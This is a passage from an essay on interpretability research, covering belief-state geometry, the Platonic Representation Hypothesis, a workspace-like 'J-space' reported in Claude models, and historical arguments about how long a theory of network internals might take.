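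Large models trained on ordinary text can therefore form the predicted geometry for a process they first encounter in a prompt. But the high figures somewhat overstate the evidence for this. Regression also recovered the beliefs surprisingly well from sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. One of the larger models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that looks at only the last three to five letters. A belief state also contains the next-token forecast, so changing one changes the other, and Balcells and colleagues could not settle whether the models use the rest of the belief state for later predictions. Two of the six researchers, Shai and Paul Riechers, also worked on the 2024 study.

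*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closer to language by hiding a known process in ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions, moving from each to a neighbouring one as if they were arranged in a ring. A small transformer trained on 100 million tokens of this text represented the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same test, so most of the 0.49 comes from recognising the current direction. The two networks differed most clearly in how they arranged their representations of the eight directions. In the first network, the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, but it did not stand out in the control network. If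 this holds up, it suggests how the circle of months might arise from the way months follow one another in text.

The theory covers English in principle, because any source of tokens counts as a hidden process of this kind if it may have infinitely many states. But nobody knows what those states are for natural language, and Jerpelea remarks that people wouldn't need language models if they could write them down. Shai and colleagues expected in 2024 that the belief states for natural language would have more dimensions than a network's activations. A real model would then have to compress them, and computational mechanics doesn't yet predict what it would discard. A model could save a great deal of space by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world, but a theorist would still have to know what the parts are.

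Shai and colleagues hope to work backwards from the geometry in a trained model to the process the model has learned. That could be a valuable way to explore a network, but it would give up the theory's main advantage, because researchers would be reading the shape off the activations instead of predicting it.

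## Structures shared between networks, and between networks and brains

An explanation of one neural network applies to others only if separately trained networks are alike. If every network had its own internal organisation, an explanation of one would no longer apply after it was retrained from new random weights. Universality is the claim that networks are alike. Simon and colleagues compare it to critical phenomena in physics, where very different materials follow the same laws near certain phase transitions. Physicists learned from that resemblance which details they could ignore.

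The weakest similarity between two networks is shared geometry, which means that they arrange inputs in the same way, for example with dogs close to wolves and far from lorries. It is the weakest because rotating a network's activation space changes what every neuron does but leaves all the distances the same. Two networks share a feature, such as a curve, if both have a direction for it. They also share a circuit if they compute that feature from simpler ones by the same steps. Barez and colleagues list universality and superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

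### Shared features and circuits

The best evidence for shared features comes from vision. Image networks commonly learn edge detectors in their first layers, similar to those in biological visual systems. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and other evidence. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single fitted linear layer. The hybrid still performed well when one network had trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

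Joining networks with a fitted layer shows that their layers hold compatible information, but not that their features match one by one, because the fitted layer can mix features freely. Researchers could compare the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn from two language models. But sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, so a mismatch between two models would be hard to interpret.

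Induction heads are the best evidence for shared circuits, since Olsson and colleagues found them in every kind of transformer they examined that had enough layers. The evidence from clock arithmetic is more mixed. Even if the different algorithms researchers have reported for it are versions of one scheme, a network's random starting weights influence which frequencies it uses. Whether two such networks have the same circuit therefore depends on whether the frequencies count as part of the circuit.

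### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured geometry. Their method takes a set of examples and finds, for each one, the k others whose activations are most similar in network f. It does the same for network g. If S_f(i) and S_g(i) are the two sets of neighbours of example i, the score is the average over all examples of

|S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k

With k = 10, two networks that agree on three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours score 0.3 for that picture.

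"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on a separate set of 19 image tasks had more closely matching neighbours (the photographs a model represents as most similar to a given one) than weak models did. The paper then compared vision models, which processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which processed the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear.

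The scores reached only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences.

The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, when they used centred kernel alignment, an older measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of examples. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. They argue that it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar very different things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but the evidence then supports agreement about close neighbours, not about the overall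 geometry.

To compare pictures with captions, they scored every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other and kept the highest score. A deeper model offers more pairings, and so more chances of a high score. With purely random neighbours this would raise the score by only a few thousandths, but activations have structure that can produce accidental matches. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenged the original analysis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance or spurious correlations, which become more numerous as representations grow.

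### Shared reality or shared data

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a statistical model of reality. They call it the Platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows, because the same world produces both. The researchers suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

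They also derive convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, the dot product of its vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two together. If snow appears in 1% of scenes, skis in 0.1%, and both in 0.05%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and K is about 3.9. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pairs of pictures then have the same probabilities as the corresponding pairs of descriptions, so K is the same for both, and a network trained on either ends up with the same similarities.

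The derivation assumes that no information is lost, which is false for real data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". If lost information limits alignment, more detailed captions should improve it, and in their experiment they did. The derivation also applies only to networks that learn by comparing pairs, while the language models in the experiments learned by predicting the next token.

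Similar biases in the training data could produce the same agreement without any convergence on reality. K depends on how often things occur together in the data, which depends in turn on what people choose to photograph and write about. Newspapers give plane crashes far more space than car crashes, in both pictures and text. A vision model and a language model trained on newspapers could therefore agree closely about crashes and be wrong in the same way, even if they had no training files in common.

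Some of Huh and colleagues' results fit the shared-data explanation. CLIP models, which train on pictures paired with text, aligned with language models better than other vision models did, and the alignment fell after further training on image classification alone. Of the 78 vision models, 56 had trained on special collections of images, some synthetic. If these were mostly the weaker models, part of the link between competence and agreement may come from training on ordinary photographs. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to reflect the biases of their data more accurately, which means they would converge on the data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks of different sizes on datasets that misrepresent the world in different ways. If the larger networks were still more alike, shared data would be a much weaker explanation.

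Philosophers have objected to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of representation align but finds no good reason for the Platonic reading. It argues that representations can't converge to reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since representations in the idealised world can converge to something definite, namely K. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a harder problem. A state that is active for dogs is also active for "dogs or distant foxes", and correlations alone can't determine which it represents. Neighbour scores are based on such correlations, so the paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

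The hypothesis is also vague about what counts as the same representation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states it as convergence "up to some transform" and notes that one can make this precise in various ways. If any transformation is allowed, all networks that keep different inputs distinct have equivalent representations, and the hypothesis is as empty as causal abstraction with unrestricted maps.

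If networks are converging on a model of reality, and brains have one too, then larger and better models should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes this prediction as a test of the hypothesis. Even if their geometry were similar, we would still know little about how either system uses the information.

### A workspace in Claude

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is one theory of how brains use information. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later helped develop a version based on neurons with long-range connections.

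Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began with whatever a model is in a position to say. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the layer's activations at one position in the text, and h_final is the last layer's activations at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects the final activations. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Combining J with the matrix that turns final activations into scores for tokens gives each token, such as "spider", a direction. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be made by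 adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

Gurnee and colleagues set five criteria for a workspace. The model should be able to report what is in it, bring a concept into it on instruction, reason with its contents, and use the same content for many tasks. Routine processing should not need it. The method selects directions by their effect on the model's output, which guaranteed some success on the first criterion but not on the other four.

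To test reasoning, the researchers gave Sonnet a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test one concept in several uses, they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. They then tried the same kind of swap on 16 such tasks, covering countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength, with the lowest success rate on numbers.

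The results on routine processing are the most interesting. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, the character count was absent from the J-space while the model was deciding where to break a line, but appeared when someone asked for it. Suppressing the ten most active directions at each position across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

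The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory describes. It behaves like a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time. The layers of neurons amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads seemed to specialise in passing them between positions. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. Removing the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that best relayed J-space content reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of other heads did not reduce them.

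### What the comparison with brains adds

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. The brain sustains a workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and its roughly 25 active directions far exceed the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, though many of the 25 are facets of one idea. Dehaene and Naccache also looked for "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. In response to their draft, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later ones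 settled on one country. The theory predicts this, but nonlinear networks often produce sharp transitions, so the result is weak evidence for a workspace.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness, distinguish a privileged set of representations from a unified stream and from a full global workspace. They find strong evidence for the privileged set. They are less sure of the stream, because the accessible representations might influence the model through separate mechanisms. The method picks out directions that affect many later words, so many parts of the model might be expected to respond to them. It also relies on single tokens, which don't correspond neatly to concepts. The evidence doesn't show a full workspace, which would connect specialised modules and broadcast the same information to all of them.

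Butlin and his co-authors add that this picture is contested even for the human brain. A disputed theory is still useful if it leads to experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people must link two events across a delay. According to the theory, making that link requires the workspace. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results indicate that, as the theory predicted, suppressing the J-space impaired the model when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

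Researchers who borrow ideas from the theory risk borrowing its reputation and vocabulary too. If they count every match as support and attribute every mismatch to differences between brains and transformers, no result can count against the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their findings are compatible with other theories of consciousness, so the matches don't favour this one over its rivals. A simpler explanation is that a common format lets one part of a network write a result once and many others read it, which would be useful whether or not brains do the same. Most of the interventions would be just as informative without the comparison to brains.

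Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible thinking, one that brains and machines reach independently. So far the evidence comes mainly from a few models from one company, which probably share much of their training data and methods. According to the introduction to the commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Testing models from several developers, with different architectures and data, would be a better test of the idea.

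### Laws and explanations

The appearance of edge detectors in early layers is an informal empirical law. Induction heads are also a law, and their mechanism is known. The rise in alignment as models become more competent is a candidate law, but it depends on the choice of measure, and nobody has derived how steep it should be or why the scores stop at 0.16. The derivation from co-occurrence is an explanation, though it strictly applies only to an idealised world. The pressures towards convergence are also proposed explanations, but they yield no numbers. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps explain how particular Claude models answer certain questions. If models from different developers all had a workspace, that would be a law, but we would still need to explain why training produces one.

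## The historical case that a theory will take decades

Kepler's third law went without a correct explanation for 68 years, and most of the regularities that researchers have found in networks still have none. Some people conclude from histories like this that a theory of network internals is a long way off. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Explanatory theories have usually arrived decades after people began to study the phenomena.
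2. The delay came more from the difficulty of finding the right concepts than from a lack of data.
3. Interpretability researchers still lack agreed concepts.
4. A theory of network internals is therefore probably decades away.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because researchers already have nearly perfect data about networks. If earlier scientists were mostly waiting for better measurements, their delays are little evidence of how long a theory of networks will take, but perfect measurements won't remove the delay if the scientists were waiting for ideas. Few people defend the whole argument, though several have defended parts of it, some without drawing its conclusion.

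### Glassmakers and mathematicians

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) in reply to Neel Nanda's proposal for more pragmatic interpretability. He compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen ground fine glass into spectacles. In October 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied to patent a device that made distant things look near. Galileo heard of it in Venice in June 1609, built his own within days and soon increased the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships fifty miles away. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons beside Jupiter.

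Bau thinks AI researchers are at a similar point, since they have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart. He wants them to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no use, and to "keep doing good long-term science". He doesn't say how long it will take. In his own example, only fifteen months passed between Lipperhey's application and Galileo's first sight of the moons. But Italians had made spectacles since the 1280s, more than three centuries before Lipperhey, and the theory that explained why moons circle Jupiter came 77 years after Galileo saw them. When a reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, Bau added that Galileo already found Copernicus's sun-centred system compelling. Galileo's observations mattered so much because astronomers could use them to test a sixty-year-old theory.

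*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a mathematician's essay that was online by February 2023, comes closer to predicting a long wait. It argues that making interpretability reliable on large models may require a much more general mathematical theory than we have. Finding correct statements and proving them is slow, and engineers keep changing what they build, which makes it hard to know how general the theory should be. Informal observations also accumulate faster than anyone can study them, so mathematicians tend to add rigour to what others have already found.

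The essay's main example is algebraic topology, which describes shapes by their holes. The idea is easy to picture, but the work starts with dull details such as the boundary of a triangle with corners a, b and c:

∂(abc) = bc − ac + ab

The signs keep track of each edge's direction. The boundary of an edge ab is b − a, so taking the boundary a second time gives

(c − b) − (c − a) + (b − a) = 0

A boundary therefore has no boundary of its own. A hole shows up as a closed loop that isn't the boundary of anything in the shape. This definition looks nothing like the original picture, but it also works in a hundred dimensions, which nobody can picture. Henri Poincaré laid the foundations of the subject in 1895, and Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod published axioms for it fifty years later.

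The essay's author expects early theorems about networks to be just as remote from what people want to know about AI systems. The author thinks developing the theory would take experienced researchers "many, many years" and that people on short-term grants are unlikely to manage it. In a later comment, the author called the work "really slow and difficult" but was more hopeful than a few years earlier because of the neural tangent kernel and better research on toy models.

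Engineering has changed less in one respect than this argument suggests, since language models still mostly use the transformer, which dates from 2017. Mathematicians can also make useful progress quickly. Four years after the neural tangent kernel appeared, Yang and colleagues had used the theory of wide networks to transfer training settings from small models to large ones. But no theorem about features or circuits has yet had a comparable use.

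Ziming Liu, who co-wrote papers on clock arithmetic and scaling laws, thinks the physics of AI is "still far from arriving". In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025) he places AI development mostly at the stage of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose observations Kepler used. He thinks even the observations are primitive, because most people only tune their models to improve a few performance scores. This seems harsh, since scaling laws are empirical laws much as Kepler's were. But in *What's the difference* (2026) he calls the physics of AI technically simpler than physics, which he estimates has taken about 400 years since Newton (340 is closer), and says publication culture is mainly what holds it back. If he is right, how long a theory takes depends on what researchers choose to work on, which the second premise leaves out.

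Others expect useful results sooner. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Even if such a tool arrives by then, a theory could still be decades away. Neuroscientists have used MRI to watch brain activity since the early 1990s and still have no accepted theory of how the brain produces thought.

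### Waiting for a concept or for a measurement

The history of planetary motion best supports the second premise. Tycho observed the planets from the island of Hven between 1576 and 1597, and by 1619 Kepler had used the observations to find his three laws. But Kepler lacked the idea of inertia. He thought a planet would stop unless something pushed it along its path, so he looked for a force that pushes planets around the sun. Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law also needed the formula for the force in circular motion, which Christiaan Huygens worked out in an equivalent form in 1659 and published in 1673. By 1684 Robert Hooke, Edmond Halley and Christopher Wren all suspected that the sun's pull weakens with the square of distance. Newton had better measurements than Kepler, including a new figure for the size of the earth, but Kepler's data would have been enough to suggest the inverse-square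 law.

A modern experiment supports this reading. According to notes on *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), researchers gave machine-learning methods only Tycho's and Kepler's observations of Mars. Neural networks could fit the data and fill its gaps. Symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that match the data, could recover parts of Kepler's laws and of Newton's law of gravitation. But people still had to interpret the variables and supply concepts such as acceleration and force.

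The history of heat is more mixed. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. In modern form, his answer is that the share can never exceed

1 − T_cold/T_hot

where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, and releases it at 293, room temperature, can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. Carnot reached this limit while believing that heat was a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up, like water through a mill. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, which showed that one could turn into the other. Rudolf Clausius then reconciled the two results in 1850. Clausius needed a new concept, energy,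 and Joule's new measurements. Nor was the concept the main obstacle for the whole period, because few people before Carnot were looking for a general theory of engines.

In *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), Daniel Tan jokes about how entropy, which Clausius later introduced, would look to someone without thermodynamics. It seems to rise when a system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, so they would conclude that it "must be polysemantic".

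The discovery of DNA's structure fits the second premise badly. Gregor Mendel reported in 1866 that one of his crosses between pea plants had produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, about three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random. If a single "round" copy is enough to make a seed round, a quarter of the seeds should be wrinkled. Almost nobody took notice until 1900, so neglect accounts for 34 of the 87 years between Mendel's paper and the structure of DNA. Biologists spent most of the rest doing experiments to learn where genes are and what they are made of. The final step depended on X-ray pictures of DNA, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took the sharpest one only in 1952.

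Concepts helped here too. In a 1944 book, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that a gene must be an "aperiodic crystal", solid enough to last but with a non-repeating order that can carry information. James Watson and Francis Crick both said the book had influenced them. But they couldn't have learned from his argument that the molecule has two strands. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, puts more emphasis on instruments, and begins by observing that many turning points in science came when a new tool let people see in finer detail.

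### Two theories in thirteen years

Some theories arrived much faster once a subject opened up. Physicists went from Niels Bohr's first model of the atom in 1913 to a full quantum mechanics in 1926. Bohr started from an empirical law. In 1885 Johann Balmer had found that the wavelengths λ of hydrogen's visible light obey

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²)

where R is a constant and n is 3, 4, 5 and so on. With n = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. Bohr calculated R from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant by assuming that electrons could occupy only certain orbits. He had no deeper reason for the assumption, and his model failed for helium. Werner Heisenberg in 1925 and Schrödinger in 1926 replaced it with theories in which the permitted energies follow from more general equations.

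Biologists also took thirteen years to get from the structure of DNA in 1953 to the complete genetic code in 1966. DNA has four chemical letters, and cells use them to specify twenty amino acids, the units of proteins. Pairs of letters give only 16 combinations, so the code had to use at least three letters at a time, which gives 64. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant explanation for the number twenty. They assumed that a cell must never find a valid triplet by starting to read at the wrong letter. This rules out triplets of one repeated letter, such as AAA. The other 60 fall into groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, and only one triplet in each group can be valid, which leaves exactly twenty.

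That theory of the genetic code was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract an artificial message of one repeated letter, and it produced a chain of a single amino acid. Biochemists worked out the rest of the code by experiment. The resulting table of 64 entries doesn't explain why each triplet has the meaning it does. Crick suggested in 1968 that much of the assignment might be an accident that evolution couldn't undo. The history of the genetic code is therefore better evidence of how quickly scientists can fill in a description once they have the right tools than of how long a theory takes.

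Physics has more extreme examples in both directions. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks, because physicists already pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that could split. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, was discovered in 1911 but not explained until 1957. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a second kind in 1986, and it still has no accepted theory after forty years of excellent data. These cases support the second premise but make it hard to use for forecasting, because a theory can arrive in weeks if someone already has the concept it needs, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether anyone does.

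### When the clock starts

Each of these histories has several plausible starting dates. Here are two for each theory:

| Theory | Earlier start | Wait | Later start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, 1687 | Tycho begins observing on Hven, 1576 | 111 years | Huygens publishes on circular motion, 1673 | 14 years |
| Thermodynamics, 1850 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 138 years | Carnot's book, 1824 | 26 years |
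| Structure of DNA, 1953 | Mendel's paper, 1866 | 87 years | Oswald Avery's evidence that genes are DNA, 1944 | 9 years |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | Joseph von Fraunhofer maps dark lines in sunlight, 1814 | 112 years | Bohr's atom, 1913 | 13 years |
| Genetic code, 1966 | Mendel's paper, 1866 | 100 years | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 13 years |

The median wait for a theory is 111 years from the earlier dates and 13 from the later ones. If the longer wait applied to neural networks, counting from 2012, when deep networks began to win image-recognition contests, a theory would arrive in 2123. If the shorter wait applied, counting from the toy model of superposition in 2022, it would arrive in 2035.

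Neither way of counting is much good for forecasting. People can pick the later dates only because they know what happened next. Carnot's book attracted almost no attention for ten years, and nobody in 1824 could have known that it would lead to thermodynamics. The toy model may turn out like Carnot's book or like Crick's elegant code. With the earlier dates, much of the wait passed before anyone was looking for the theory. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* mentions that people practised selective breeding before Mendelian genetics. They had done so for thousands of years, but hardly any were trying to work out the laws of heredity.

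The table also can't include phenomena that still lack a theory, such as turbulence and the newer superconductors, so it makes the typical wait look too short. The first premise is therefore true of many famous theories but doesn't give a usable estimate of the wait. "Decades" fairly describes the middle of a range from weeks to more than a century.

### The missing concepts

Recent work supports the third premise. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that research on interpretable AI is ill-posed because the community has no agreed definition of interpretability. Some earlier definitions are intuitive, such as calling a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, but it is unclear how a designer would turn them into general principles for building a model. Another researcher claimed in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition exists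 or ever will. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (ICML 2026) repeats the complaint that existing definitions can't be formally tested, and proposes replacing them with four symmetries, which are properties of a model that should survive certain changes.

A science can make a lot of progress without agreed definitions, though. Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* while admitting that no definition of a species satisfied all naturalists. Interpretability researchers have no watertight definition of full understanding, but Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse circuits, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that they can do without one for now, just as AI engineers have made rapid progress without a good definition of general intelligence. Gao adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his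 colleagues can devise, so they currently use weaker measures and try to improve on those.

This is a good answer to worries about the word "interpretability", which names a goal. It is less convincing for "feature". A law about features would need a clear definition of a feature, much as Newton's laws needed definite ideas of force and mass. Researchers can't agree whether the months of the year are one feature or twelve.

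Tan argues that, without the right concepts, even perfect experiments may reveal little. He cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran three old video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, but a careless observer could conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Engineers understand the chip completely in terms of logic gates and registers, which the removals didn't reveal. Interpretability researchers often remove or replace parts of a network too, and Tan thinks such experiments aren't very useful without a more advanced way of interpreting them. The clock-arithmetic circuit is a more hopeful example,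 because researchers already had the concept they needed, waves.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn described how a science develops before and after it has a paradigm, which is a shared set of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers gather facts more or less at random. Afterward, they solve puzzles within it until anomalies accumulate and lead to a crisis, and a new paradigm eventually replaces the old one.

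Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic in 2020 because its researchers didn't agree on how to judge one another's work. Those from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah's team preferred the standard of natural science, that a claim about a network should be falsifiable. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online collection of interpretability research, also called the field pre-paradigmatic and warned that researchers in a young field don't yet know which statistics to collect and that numbers can mislead them.

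*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues instead that the wider field already has two paradigms. Researchers in the intrinsic paradigm believe that people can explain only models designed to be explained, while those in the post-hoc paradigm believe they can explain ordinary models after training. Both have trouble ensuring that explanations match what the model does, and the paper recommends looking beyond them.

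Lee Sharkey, who also led the review of the field's open problems, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start. Sharkey says researchers inherited it from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. From these fields came the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. The methods are also similar. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with images and a cat's neurons in 1959. They also delete parts of a network, much as neuroscientists switch off brain tissue by cooling it. In 2021 they reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump, similar to the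 human neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005, which responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, just showing that networks contained structure people could understand was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. The second began in 2022 with the toy model of superposition and the search for sparse dictionaries. By June 2025 Sharkey thought that problems with features and dictionaries had brought this wave to a crisis too, and that DeepMind's disappointing results that March had been the last straw. He didn't claim that the second wave was over, and he praised some of the work it was still producing.

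The end of the first wave is a small example of how long a missing concept can hold up a field. Researchers had noticed polysemantic neurons in deep networks by 2016, and Olah stressed the difficulty they posed in 2018. A practical response came in 2022 and 2023. The delay was short because the concept was already available in neuroscience, where such neurons had perhaps been known since 1998 as neurons with mixed selectivity. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had published the essential method of sparse coding in 1996. The delay could have been shorter, though Sharkey doubts that more familiarity with neuroscience would have saved a huge amount of time.

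Sharkey suggests that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, although he says it doesn't yet deserve the name. It would make mechanisms the basic unit and define a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism, which would supply one of the missing definitions. Adam Shai, who had found the predicted fractal in a transformer's activations, replied that breaking up weights didn't sound very different from breaking up activations. Sharkey accepted that the approach would resemble the second wave, because it is meant to solve the second wave's problems.

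Part of the dispute is over what "pre-paradigmatic" means. Sharkey concedes that the field could be called pre-paradigmatic if it counts as a branch of machine learning, and several people who use the label seem to mean only that the field lacks a good paradigm. Other readers questioned how much the field owes to neuroscience, since most sciences have a way of switching a part off to see what happens.

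The choice does change the starting date. If the field is pre-paradigmatic, it is perhaps a decade old and most of a typical wait lies ahead. If Sharkey is right, people have been working within the same framework since at least 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues examined the first-layer weights of a small network, and arguably since Hubel and Wiesel's work in 1959. Adding the table's longer median of 111 years to 1959 gives 2070, while adding it to 2012 gives 2123.

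Another way of counting has the opposite effect. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases in which one knows only how long something has lasted so far. If the present is a random moment in the whole period, the chance that the rest will be at least r times as long as the part already gone is

1/(1 + r)

With r = 1, there is an even chance that the wait is less than half over. The median date for a theory is then 2040 if the wait began in 2012, 2066 if it began in 1986, and 2093 if it began in 1959. These dates aren't serious forecasts, since the rule ignores everything known about networks. But the reasoning behind them is sensible, because if able people have used a framework for decades without finding a theory, that is some evidence against the framework.

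Shai made a similar point about neuroscience. He thinks its progress has been slow partly because it has the wrong framework. He sees weak evidence for this in artificial networks, where experiments are easy but the same approach has still made limited progress. Sharkey agreed that the framework might be wrong, but he doesn't think the slow history of neuroscience shows how far away the right one is. He thinks the next set of ideas could be close to the current ones. He also attributes much of the slow progress to the difficulty of doing this kind of science on brains, which people who study artificial networks mostly don't face.

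## Whether networks can be understood faster than earlier subjects

If neuroscience has been slow mainly because experiments on brains are difficult, as Sharkey suspects, people who study artificial networks should make faster progress. They know the training rule exactly, can record every weight and activation, and can repeat an experiment with only one thing changed.

Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford University, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* against the view that accurate explanations of large models will always be too complicated to be useful. Potts writes that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer, makes the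 same comparison in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, which would mean that hardly anyone has tried yet.

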